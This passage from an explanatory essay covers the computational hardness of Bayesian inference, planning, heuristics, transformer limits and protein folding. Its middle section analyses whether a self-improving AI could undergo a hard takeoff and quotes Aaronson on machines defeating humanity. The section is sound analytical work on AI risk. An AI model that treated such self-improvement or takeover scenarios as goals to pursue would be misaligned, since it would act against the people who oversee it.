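A low error rate on a large random sample of new data shows that the network will usually be right on data from the same source, but it doesn't show where the remaining errors are. The random-walk network could make an illegal turn at every position that is both late in the ride and far from the destination and still be right at 99.9% of ordinary positions. These late, distant positions are 54 times as common in the map-drawing test, so the same network would be wrong more than 5% of the time in that test.

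More generally, if no situation is more than c times as common under new conditions as it was in the original test, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of c. This guarantee is useful only when c is small, and it sets no limit on errors in situations that never came up in the test.

Errors also add up over a long plan. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a plan with 40 steps fails about 4% of the time, and one with 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

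Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a shop's lights are on exactly when its door is unlocked. A record of this is enough to plan a visit, but not to tell whether the door will still open during a power cut. A network could predict the record perfectly whichever answer it had learned, so someone would have to test it on a power cut to find out, much as the taxi researchers did with detours.

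## Reasoning with a probabilistic model already in hand

Suppose we had a perfect model of a town, covering when shops open, who talks to whom and how the weather affects all of it. Answering questions with it is NP-hard if it consists of strict rules like the dinner-party conditions. But most knowledge about people is probabilistic, and theorists usually study reasoning with such knowledge in Bayesian networks.

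A Bayesian network has a set of variables and arrows between them that show which variables directly affect which. The arrows never form a cycle. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of the world is the product of one entry from each table:

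Pr(v₁, …, vₙ) = Pr(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × Pr(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Take a shop that is open half the time and has a cleaner who is in 20% of the time, whether or not it is open. Both affect the lights:

| Shop | Cleaner | Probability that the lights are on |
|---|---|---|
| open | in | 95% |
| open | away | 95% |
| closed | in | 90% |
| closed | away | 10% |

A passer-by sees the shop's lights on. The shop is open with its lights on 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time. It is closed with its lights on 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 13% of the time. So the probability that it is open, given the lights, is 47.5 / (47.5 + 13), or about 79%. If the passer-by then notices the cleaner's bicycle and concludes that she is in, the probability drops to 51%, because her presence would also explain the lights.

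A Bayesian network with 100 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, needs at most 800 probabilities, while a table of all its possible states would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. This makes Bayesian networks a compact format for a world model, but even a small network can encode a very hard reasoning problem.

### A dinner party inside a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network. For the dinner party, each guest becomes a variable that is "coming" with probability 1/2. Each condition becomes a variable whose parents are the three guests it mentions. This variable is true with probability 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A chain of further variables combines the conditions two at a time, and the last one is true only if they all hold.

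With Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, 10 of the 16 possible guest lists satisfy all three conditions, so the last variable is true with probability 10/16. For n guests, the probability is the number of valid guest lists divided by 2ⁿ. It is above zero exactly when a valid list exists, so anyone who can calculate this probability can solve 3-SAT.

Multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ also gives the number of valid lists. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as counting solutions in general. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. For example, if each condition offers only two alternatives, a fast algorithm finds a valid guest list, but nobody knows a fast way to count the valid lists. A fast counting method would make it possible to quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes all of NP and probably much more.

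According to Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Roth proved that estimating probabilities to within some percentage is as hard as exact counting. That would be surprising, because Larry Stockmeyer found in the 1980s that anyone who could solve NP problems quickly could also estimate such counts quickly, so the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Estimating is still NP-hard, though, because the estimate would have to distinguish zero from any positive number.

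### Estimates are easy until there is evidence

In practice, it is usually enough to know a probability to within a percentage point or so. One can then simulate the network. Starting with the variables that have no parents, a computer chooses each value at random with the probability in its table. Repeating this many times and counting how often the shop is open gives an estimate of the probability. According to Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the truth with 95% confidence if the number of samples is at least

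ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01, this is 18,445 samples, regardless of how many variables the network has. Each additional decimal place of accuracy requires 100 times as many samples.

Simulation doesn't solve 3-SAT. If only one of 2¹⁰⁰ guest lists is valid, the simulation will almost certainly never produce it and will estimate the probability of a valid list as zero. The absolute error is tiny, but the estimate can't be used to decide whether a valid list exists.

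The passer-by's question was harder because it asked for a probability given some evidence. The simplest method, rejection sampling, simulates the whole network and discards every sample that doesn't match the evidence. If the evidence has a probability of one in a billion, getting 18,445 matching samples takes about 18 trillion attempts.

Evidence this improbable is ordinary. Thirty independent yes-or-no observations, each with a probability of 1/2, have a joint probability of about one in a billion. With 100 such observations, the exascale machine would need about 740 million years, even if it could simulate the network in a single step. A world model that uses all its observations of a person would have far more than 100.

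Better methods exist, but none works for every network if P differs from NP. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* reviews a 1993 theorem by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby. Under the same assumption, the theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates conditional probabilities to within any fixed error below 1/2, even when only one variable is observed and each variable has at most three parents. Always answering 50% already guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so no polynomial-time algorithm can have a better fixed error guarantee across all networks than that constant answer.

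To see why, suppose a fast algorithm could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.49. The host of a large dinner party could use it to find a valid guest list:

1. Ask for the probability that Ana comes, given that all the conditions hold.
2. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is at least 0.01, so some valid list includes Ana. Invite her. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below 0.99, so some valid list leaves her out. Don't invite her.
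3. Fix this choice in the network, ask about Ben, and continue through the guests.

For 100 guests, this takes 100 questions. The host then checks the finished list, and if it breaks a condition, no valid list existed. Very rough estimates would therefore be enough to solve 3-SAT.

The difficulty of estimating a probability depends on whether there is evidence and on how one measures the error:

| | Within a fixed number of percentage points | Within a fixed percentage of the true value |
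|---|---|---|
| No evidence | easy, by simulation | NP-hard |
| With evidence | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Huggins suggests that asking for probabilities at all may be a mistake, and that one could instead draw typical states of the world that match the evidence. Some distributions, including the dinner-party network without evidence, are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to calculate. But given the evidence that all the conditions hold, every sample from that network is a valid guest list, so a fast sampling method would also solve 3-SAT.

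### How randomness in the world helps

The dinner-party network is unusual because its conditions hold with probability 0 or 1. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) point out that the hardness result with a single observed variable requires probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They found a fast sampling algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities.

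They measure how extreme a network is by dividing, for each value of each variable, the highest probability that the parents can give it by the lowest. The shop's lights are off with probability 90% if the shop is closed and the cleaner is away, and 5% if the shop is open, so the ratio is 18, the largest in that network. In the dinner-party network, the largest ratio is infinite. If the largest ratio and the number of observed variables are both limited, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and its estimates are good even in percentage terms.

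Huggins is too optimistic in concluding that inference is tractable as long as the variables are really random, because the number of observations matters too. Kwisthout notes that if this number can grow with the network, estimation is NP-hard for any error below 1/2, however close to 1 the largest ratio is. Many weak clues can add up to near certainty. For example, if each of 30 independent observations is twice as likely when a condition holds as when it doesn't, together they multiply the odds of the condition by about a billion.

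Much of this research was for medical systems that infer diseases from symptoms. Chavez and Cooper's *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* presents a sampling method for these networks that is efficient "in many circumstances". A doctor interpreting three uncertain test results faces an easier problem than a system that has read ten years of someone's messages.

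### Treewidth and exact answers

Exact inference can also be fast, even in a very large network, if the connections are simple enough. Suppose a rumour passes along a line of 100 people, each of whom repeats it correctly with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, but nobody has to consider them one by one, because the probability that each person hears the original version can be calculated from the probability for the person before. It is 0.9 for the second person, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the third, and so on.

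Treewidth measures how far a network is from allowing this. To calculate it, one ignores the direction of the arrows and links any two variables that share a child. (The shop and the cleaner are linked because they are alternative explanations for the lights.) One then covers the network with overlapping groups of variables and arranges the groups in a tree. Every linked pair must appear together in at least one group, and all the groups that contain a given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. The rumour has a treewidth of 1, because the groups can be pairs of neighbours. The shop network has a treewidth of 2.

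The standard algorithm works through the tree and passes a summary from each group to the next. For yes-or-no variables, a group of k variables needs a table with 2ᵏ entries. The running time is therefore linear in the size of the network and exponential only in its treewidth, as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A network with 1,000 variables needs about two million table entries if its treewidth is 10, but if its treewidth is 100, a single table needs 2¹⁰¹ entries.

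People who build Bayesian networks try to keep the treewidth small by giving each variable few parents. This often helps, but it doesn't guarantee a small treewidth. If a million households live on a square grid and each is influenced only by its neighbours to the north and west, no household has more than two parents, yet the treewidth is at least 1,000. People in real towns influence each other in overlapping circles of friends, colleagues and relatives, so a detailed model of a town would probably have a large treewidth too. The standard algorithm would then be impractical for exact answers, though estimates might still be feasible. Kwisthout observes that the conditions that make estimation fast, such as noisy variables and few observations, are quite different from the one that makes exact inference fast.

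Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag also proved that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. If the October 2026 refutation of that hypothesis stands, their theorem no longer rules anything out. Martin Grohe proved a similar theorem about constraint problems from a weaker assumption, so a version for Bayesian networks may still hold. Exact inference remains NP-hard either way. But it is a form of counting, and the new algorithm counts solutions in subexponential time, so the worst-case running times for many networks may be lower than theorists expected.

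### Markov chains and messages in loops

For networks with a large treewidth, practitioners mostly use methods with weaker guarantees. One is Markov chain sampling. The computer starts with any state of the world that matches the evidence, then repeatedly picks an unobserved variable and draws a new value for it at random, using its probabilities given the current values of all the other variables. It never has to throw samples away. If no probability in the network is zero, the computer eventually visits each state with the correct frequency, whatever state it started in.

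The guarantee doesn't include a useful time limit, and it can't for networks in general, because a method that was always fast and correct would solve 3-SAT quickly. Suppose two colleagues have lunch at the café on half of all days and at the canteen on the rest, and they eat together on all but one day in a million. If the chain starts with both at the café, it can only get them to the canteen by moving one of them first, which happens about once in a million tries. After 100,000 steps, the results would look stable, as if the colleagues never used the canteen. Theorists have proved that the chain converges quickly for some families of networks, mainly ones in which variables affect each other only weakly.

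Another method is belief propagation, in which each variable repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of what it has received from the others. If the connections form no loops, this gives exact answers, as with the rumour. Practitioners also use it on networks with loops, where a rumour can return to the person who started it and count as independent confirmation. This "loopy" version may never settle on an answer, or may settle on a wrong one, but it still works extremely well for some purposes, such as correcting errors in digital transmissions.

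### Planning with incomplete information

Planning is harder still, because each action changes both the state of the world and what the planner observes. If the planner always sees the complete state, and the states are few enough to list, it can find the best plan quickly by working backwards from the last step. If it sees only part of the state, it may need a different action for every history of observations. With two possible observations at each step, a plan for 20 steps has to cover about a million histories. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether some plan reaches a given average payoff is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, contains NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy, and most theorists believe it is larger.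 Without a limit on the number of steps, the planning problem can be uncomputable. So if P differs from PSPACE, having a perfect model of the world doesn't guarantee a fast method for acting well in it.

### Do minds merely approximate?

People reason about uncertain situations, and many cognitive scientists describe this as Bayesian inference. Others object that the inference is NP-hard and a brain couldn't perform it in time. A common reply is that minds only approximate the right answer.

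In their 2011 letter *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij answer that approximation is usually intractable too. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the most probable combination of truth values for a set of hypotheses, given some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination nearly as probable as the best one. For any fixed q between 0 and 1, it is also NP-hard to find a combination with a probability of at least q.

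A good approximation to the best explanation could be one that is almost as probable, one that agrees with it on most of the hypotheses, or one that is among the ten most probable. Kwisthout's *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* distinguishes four such standards and argues that approximation is intractable in general under all of them.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij don't reject Bayesian models, and they accept that minds probably use many quick, inexact methods. They also accept that programs based on such methods often run fast and perform well, but they argue that these programs succeed on a restricted set of inputs, while the theory covers all inputs. They recommend stating the restriction, such as a small treewidth, and proving that it makes the problem tractable. For example, inferring someone's goals from their actions is hard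 in general if they may be pursuing many goals at once, but it becomes tractable if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest.

This is good advice, and it also counts against the later attempt, led by Iris van Rooij, to prove that human behaviour can't be learned from examples. In *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, van Rooij (2015) explained that an NP-hard theory of a mental ability need not be wrong. It may describe the ability correctly on the inputs people face, but also cover others that never arise. Guerzhoy objects to the later proof on much the same grounds.

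### Finding good heuristics

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists propose that people avoid intractable inference by using simple heuristics. For example, someone asked to predict a tennis match can pick the player they have heard of. Applying such a rule takes almost no computation. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) ask how people could have acquired a good set of rules, and prove that finding such a set is NP-hard.

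They describe an environment as a list of situations, each with the events that occur in it and the actions that would be satisfactory. A heuristic is a short list such as "if he smiles, trust him; otherwise, if he is in a hurry, refuse; otherwise wait". A toolbox is a limited number of these heuristics, plus a similar list for choosing between them. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size whose score reaches a given threshold.

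With ten events and ten actions, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, so Rich and colleagues give a reduction from the NP-hard problem of choosing k points in a network so that every other point has a link to one of them. This resembles choosing a few cues that together cover every situation. Their result holds for every fixed threshold above zero and for any process that searches for toolboxes, including learning and natural selection. Random mutations don't help either, if fast randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems.

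This result also depends on arbitrary environments. Rich and colleagues write that the basic theorem concerns "all logically possible environments", so they test whether some natural restrictions make the problem easier:

- If somebody promises that a good enough toolbox exists, finding it is still NP-hard.
- If the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time, updating a good toolbox after each change is still NP-hard. Otherwise, one could start with a tiny environment, build up any other environment piece by piece and update the toolbox along the way.
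- It also remains NP-hard if there are only two actions, exactly one of which is satisfactory in each situation.

These restrictions still allow any pattern of events and satisfactory actions. In the proof about slow change, for instance, the small steps can lead to any environment, including ones designed to be hard.

The claim about every threshold above zero is also weaker than it sounds. If exactly one of two actions works in each situation, always choosing the one that works more often succeeds at least half the time, so only thresholds above 50% can be hard to reach. Low thresholds can be hard only if there are many actions to choose from, or many situations in which nothing works. Natural selection needs only a fairly good toolbox, and the theorems leave open whether finding one is hard when much better ones exist.

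Rich and colleagues largely accept the point about arbitrary environments. They agree that the hardness may come from combinations of features that never arise in practice, and say that supporters of the toolbox theory should identify those features and rule them out. They present the theory as incomplete, not refuted. In their view, pointing out that people plainly did acquire good heuristics isn't enough, because that success needs an explanation. If a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, luck is possible, but something about the coin would be a better explanation. Psychologists also picked the best-known examples of successful heuristics, so these examples don't show that most thinking works this way.

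*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), a sequel, extends the argument to two other theories on which evolution gave people fast ways of thinking. In one, the mind consists of many specialised modules, and in the other, it makes the best use of limited computing resources. Finding a suitable design is NP-hard in both cases. Finding a mind that always chooses the best action is easy by comparison, because a short program can check every option and pick the best. Like Levin's universal search, this program is easy to write down but far too slow to use, so the difficulty can lie either in finding the method or in running it.

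The sequel ends by suggesting that the world must be "friendly" in some way and tend to present tasks that creatures can solve. This seems right and is consistent with what the two papers prove, but nobody has yet stated mathematically what makes those tasks easier than the ones in the proofs.

### What a language model can compute in one pass

These limits also apply to a language model that answers questions by reasoning. To produce one token, a transformer processes the preceding text in a single pass, and the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the text's length. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time procedure can answer every question about every Bayesian network, so no transformer can do it in one pass, whatever its weights. The argument applies to an idealised transformer that can read texts of any length, since any actual model has a maximum text length.

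The number of layers imposes a tighter limit. Suppose five cups are in a row and somebody swaps two at a time. An automaton with 120 states can track the cups by updating their order after every swap. A transformer has the same number of layers for 10 swaps as for 10,000, so it can't do one update per layer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if a transformer's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the text, a single pass can compute only what threshold circuits of fixed depth can. These circuits are networks of simple units that each check whether enough of their inputs are true. Most theorists believe that such circuits can't track the cups through arbitrarily many swaps, but nobody has proved it. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that adding blank tokens doesn't take an idealised transformer beyond these circuits, even if the number of blanks is any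 polynomial in the length of the text.

Writing down intermediate steps helps. A model can write the order of the cups after each swap, and then needs only the last line and the next swap to continue. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with a polynomial number of such steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The steps overcome the fixed number of layers but don't make NP-hard inference tractable in the worst case. These theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting, as with parities.

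With enough steps, a suitable language model could carry out the sampling method or the treewidth algorithm in its own text. But writing out 18,445 samples from a network with 100 variables would take at least 1.8 million tokens, while an ordinary program could draw them in about a second. A language model that can run code would do better to write that program, or to pass a logical problem to a dedicated solver.

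## Predicting how proteins fold

If most useful problems are as hard as reasoning with an arbitrary network, a far more intelligent machine might achieve only a little more than people do. In early 2014, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument, using protein folding as one example, to show that a "hard takeoff" won't happen. In a hard takeoff, an AI designs a smarter successor, which designs a still smarter one in less time, until machines far surpass people within weeks or even minutes.

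In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam objects that interesting problems rarely scale linearly. Modelling a molecule exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Approximate methods are faster, but the running time of even the fastest and least accurate grows as the square of the system's size. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but modelling molecules is still hard. Naam suspects that designing a mind is similar.

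### A successor 0.71 times as capable

Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its capability. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it can do twice as much design work in the same time. The square root of 2 is about 1.41, so twice the work gives a mind 1.41 times as capable. In his original post, Naam compared this 1.41 with the AI's own capability of 2 and wrote that the successor would be only 70% as intelligent as its designer (1.41 / 2 ≈ 0.71).

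This can't be right, because the AI could copy itself. The 1.41 should multiply 2, the capability of the mind that the team, with a capability of 1, had already built. A designer that does twice the work should therefore reach 1.41 × 2 ≈ 2.83. In Naam's updated post, the successor is accordingly 40% more intelligent than its designer, the next one gains 19%, and the series levels off at twice the capability of the first AI.

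The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. Let the difficulty grow as capability to the power p, and give every generation the same hardware and the same time to design its successor from scratch. A designer with capability I then builds one with capability 2 × I^(1/p), and the series approaches 2^(p/(p−1)):

| Exponent p | Ceiling, as a multiple of the human team |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 |
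| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |
| 1 | none |

Naam concludes that takeoff requires difficulty to be linear or very close to it. But a mind 2,000 times as capable as the team that started the process would matter a great deal, even if progress then stopped.

The ceiling also disappears if each designer can continue its predecessor's work. With p = 2, capability is then proportional to the square root of all the design work done so far, and it rises by about 1.5 to 2 units per generation forever. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress is steady rather than explosive.

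### From hard problems to weak machines

In a follow-up post, Naam added that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult, and that boosting intelligence may be too. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the general argument behind such remarks. It has five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the inputs are small.
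3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger inputs than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that each AI will have only small effects, and supposedly that all of them together will too. Gwern accepts the logic but calls every premise questionable or false.

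He disputes the first premise by pointing out that most hardness proofs concern exact answers to the worst inputs. An agent can often use approximate answers or methods that work on typical inputs, or it can change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines painted on the floor.

He objects to the third premise because complexity classes leave out hardware speed and code quality, so two agents can face the same growth rate and still perform very differently. How much this matters depends on the growth rate. The premise is roughly true of tasks that take 2ⁿ steps, as in the dinner party example. But if a task takes n² steps, as in Naam's example from chemistry, a machine a million times faster can handle inputs 1,000 times longer.

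The fourth premise fails wherever agents compete. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. By the rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% of the points in each game on average. Ignoring draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Contrary to the fifth premise, small advantages can also accumulate over time, as they do for an investor who beats the market by 1% a year. Humans have only 113 times as many neurons as cats, and the returns on each extra neuron have probably diminished, but people now determine what happens to most other species.

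An AI wouldn't even need to be better than people at any single task, since its owners could run many copies. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff is unlikely, but his reason is that testing ideas takes time. If the first AI occupies all 10,000 of its computers and needs 12 hours to train and test each idea, 1,000 ideas take 1.4 years. But if computing keeps getting cheaper at the historical rate, a single computer could run the same AI 20 years later. Hertling expects many fast copies to transform the world without a sudden jump in intelligence.

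In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that if P differs from NP, that limits human brains just as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly. Hardness is still relevant to what machines can achieve, though. Aaronson also warns in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll* that asking explicitly for optimal solutions often turns up the hard instances.

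Gwern's objections refute the claim that complexity theory shows AI will be weak, but they don't show that AI will be powerful. He says that establishing real limits on AI would take a much more detailed analysis, one that links computing resources to performance on particular tasks, and that performance to economic or military outcomes.

### Diminishing returns are a measurement

Naam may still be right that each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, where doubling the total research effort multiplies the result by 2^r. If difficulty grows as the square of the result and designers build on earlier work, r is 1/2. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their research output grows in proportion to their capability. If r is below 1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each takes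 less time, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

No hardness theorem determines r, because r depends on how research is going and which problems remain. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a condition that favours Naam. Growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time for each feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Delays such as Hertling's 12-hour tests could prevent this.

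Naam now argues from data too. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models performed on real research tasks. The models succeeded without help only 86% of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

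He also saw no sign that progress was speeding up, but there is now evidence that it has sped up at one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published version, and that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

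Doubling the pace is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the pace will keep doubling. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Evidence from protein folding can't settle that question, which is about economics and research, but it does test Naam's assumption that problems with terrible worst-case scaling will stay hard in practice.

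### Folding on a grid

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, made from 20 common kinds. In a cell, most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the 1960s, Christian Anfinsen showed that a small protein could regain its shape after he had unravelled it with chemicals, so the sequence of amino acids must determine the shape of such proteins. The usual hypothesis is that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one.

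Theorists study a simplified version called the HP model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985. Every amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid on its own point and consecutive ones on neighbouring points. A contact is a pair of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not in the chain. The task is to fold the chain to make as many contacts as possible, which mimics how real proteins bury their water-avoiding parts.

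Take the chain HPPHPPH on a flat square grid. Laid out straight, it has no contacts. This fold has two, between the first and fourth amino acids and between the fourth and seventh:

| 2: P | 3: P | |
|---|---|---|
| **1: H** | **4: H** | 5: P |
| | **7: H** | 6: P |

No fold does better. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, the chain alternates between black and white squares, so an amino acid in an odd position can only touch one in an even position. The first and seventh can therefore never touch.

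Long chains are much harder. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether a chain has a fold with a given number of contacts is NP-complete on a three-dimensional grid. Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid that year. Berger and Leighton took the problem of packing items of different sizes into boxes of fixed capacity and translated it into a chain whose H's can form a perfect cube exactly when the items fit.

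Fast methods guarantee only part of the best score. William Hart and Sorin Istrail found a method for the flat grid in 1995 that always achieves about a quarter of the possible contacts. Suppose a chain has 100 H's in odd positions and 100 in even ones. Apart from the ends, each amino acid has four neighbouring points and the chain takes up two of them, so there are at most about 200 contacts. The method works as follows:

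1. Find a point in the chain that has at least half of the odd H's on one side and at least half of the even H's on the other. Such a point always exists. Walking along the chain, one stops as soon as one has passed half of either kind, and at least half of the other kind still lies ahead.
2. Bend the chain back on itself there.
3. Push everything else outwards in loops, so that the 50 odd H's line up opposite the 50 even ones.

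This gives about 50 contacts. Alantha Newman raised the guarantee on the flat grid to a third in 2002. In three dimensions, Hart and Istrail guarantee three eighths (0.375), which Newman and Matthias Ruhl improved to 0.37501 in 2004.

These ratios would be of little use to a biologist even if real proteins folded on grids, because what matters is the protein's shape. A fold with a third as many contacts as the best fold can look nothing like it, and even one with 99% as many might have a different shape.

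### Why natural proteins fold quickly

In the usual version of a calculation that Cyrus Levinthal presented in 1969, each of a protein's 100 amino acids can take three local positions, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A chain that tried 10¹³ shapes per second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet real proteins of this length often fold within seconds.

Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. A search can be easy even with a large number of candidates, as in the example of the rumour with 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories. If local positions along the chain didn't affect each other, and the chain could keep each correct one it found, a few hundred tries would be enough. In real proteins they do affect each other, but Robert Zwanzig and colleagues calculated in 1992 that even a modest energy penalty for wrong local positions reduces the folding time from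 astronomical to realistic.

This raises the possibility that nature has a fast method for an NP-hard problem. If so, one could translate a 3-SAT formula into a chain, make the protein and read the answer from its shape. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) examines protein folding, soap bubbles, quantum computers and other physical systems, and doesn't believe any of them would solve NP-complete problems efficiently. A protein that encoded a difficult packing problem would probably get stuck in a shape more stable than similar ones but far from the most stable.

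Natural proteins are different because evolution selected them. An organism can't reproduce if its essential proteins fold too slowly, so selection favours sequences for which nearly every partly folded shape can move towards the same stable one. Most random sequences lack this property, and presumably so do most of the chains in the NP-hardness proofs. Evolution has also reused successful shapes, so many different sequences fold in much the same way.

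Cells also don't solve the optimisation problem in the strict sense. Many proteins need other molecules, called chaperones, to fold properly. The working form of alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme, is less stable than the unfolded chain, but it lasts because a high energy barrier stops it from unravelling. In prion diseases, proteins change from their normal shape into a harmful one that can be extremely stable. An organism needs its proteins to reach a useful shape and keep it long enough, but that shape doesn't have to be the one with the lowest free energy.

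### AlphaFold as a heuristic

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicts the shape without searching for the lowest energy. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had determined. Given a new sequence, it works roughly like this:

1. A program searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up.
2. The network looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so such pairs are probably close in space.
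3. It combines these clues with patterns from its training and estimates how all pairs of positions relate to each other.
4. It converts the estimates into coordinates for the atoms, and repeats the process several times to refine them.

AlphaFold's running time grows roughly as the cube of the chain's length. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method of this kind could solve every instance of the grid problem. But AlphaFold's users want the shapes of natural proteins, and the related sequences give it information the grid problem doesn't include.

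AlphaFold 2's best-known test was CASP, a competition held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have determined but not yet published. In the 2020 round, it had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how many amino acids are close to their true positions. In the category for proteins without a useful known relative, its median was 87. Its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is wider than 0.96 ångströms.

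This is a strong counterexample to inferring practical difficulty from worst-case scaling. Six years after Naam's post, a heuristic was predicting many natural structures about as accurately as experimenters could measure them, even though the NP-hardness proofs still held. But the success also supports part of his case, because it depended on training data as well as computing power and clever design. Experimenters had spent about half a century determining the shapes in that data, often working for months on a single protein.

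Predicting the structure of a single protein has since become close to routine. The assessors of the 2024 CASP round reported that the entrants had collectively predicted the overall fold of every domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit). AlphaFold 3, also from 2024, predicts how proteins bind to each other, to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. In 2025, researchers released Boltz-2, which also estimates how strongly a drug binds, and BioEmu, which generates a range of shapes that a protein may move between. Complexes of antibodies with their targets, RNA without known relatives, and proteins that change shape remain much harder to predict.

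### How far to trust a prediction

AlphaFold gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it would match one found by experiment. A score above 90 counts as very high, and one below 50 often means this part of the chain has no fixed shape. When DeepMind published predictions for nearly all human proteins in 2021, 36% of the amino acids had very high confidence and another 22% scored between 70 and 90. A separate score estimates whether the parts of a protein are in the right positions relative to each other, since each part can be correct while their arrangement is wrong.

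The scores are useful because they usually agree with later experiments. But the network predicts the scores too, so they don't limit the error for a particular protein, whereas the linear program does limit it for a token vocabulary. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with experimental data. Many matched remarkably well, but some parts with very high confidence had distorted backbones or misplaced side chains. The researchers recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

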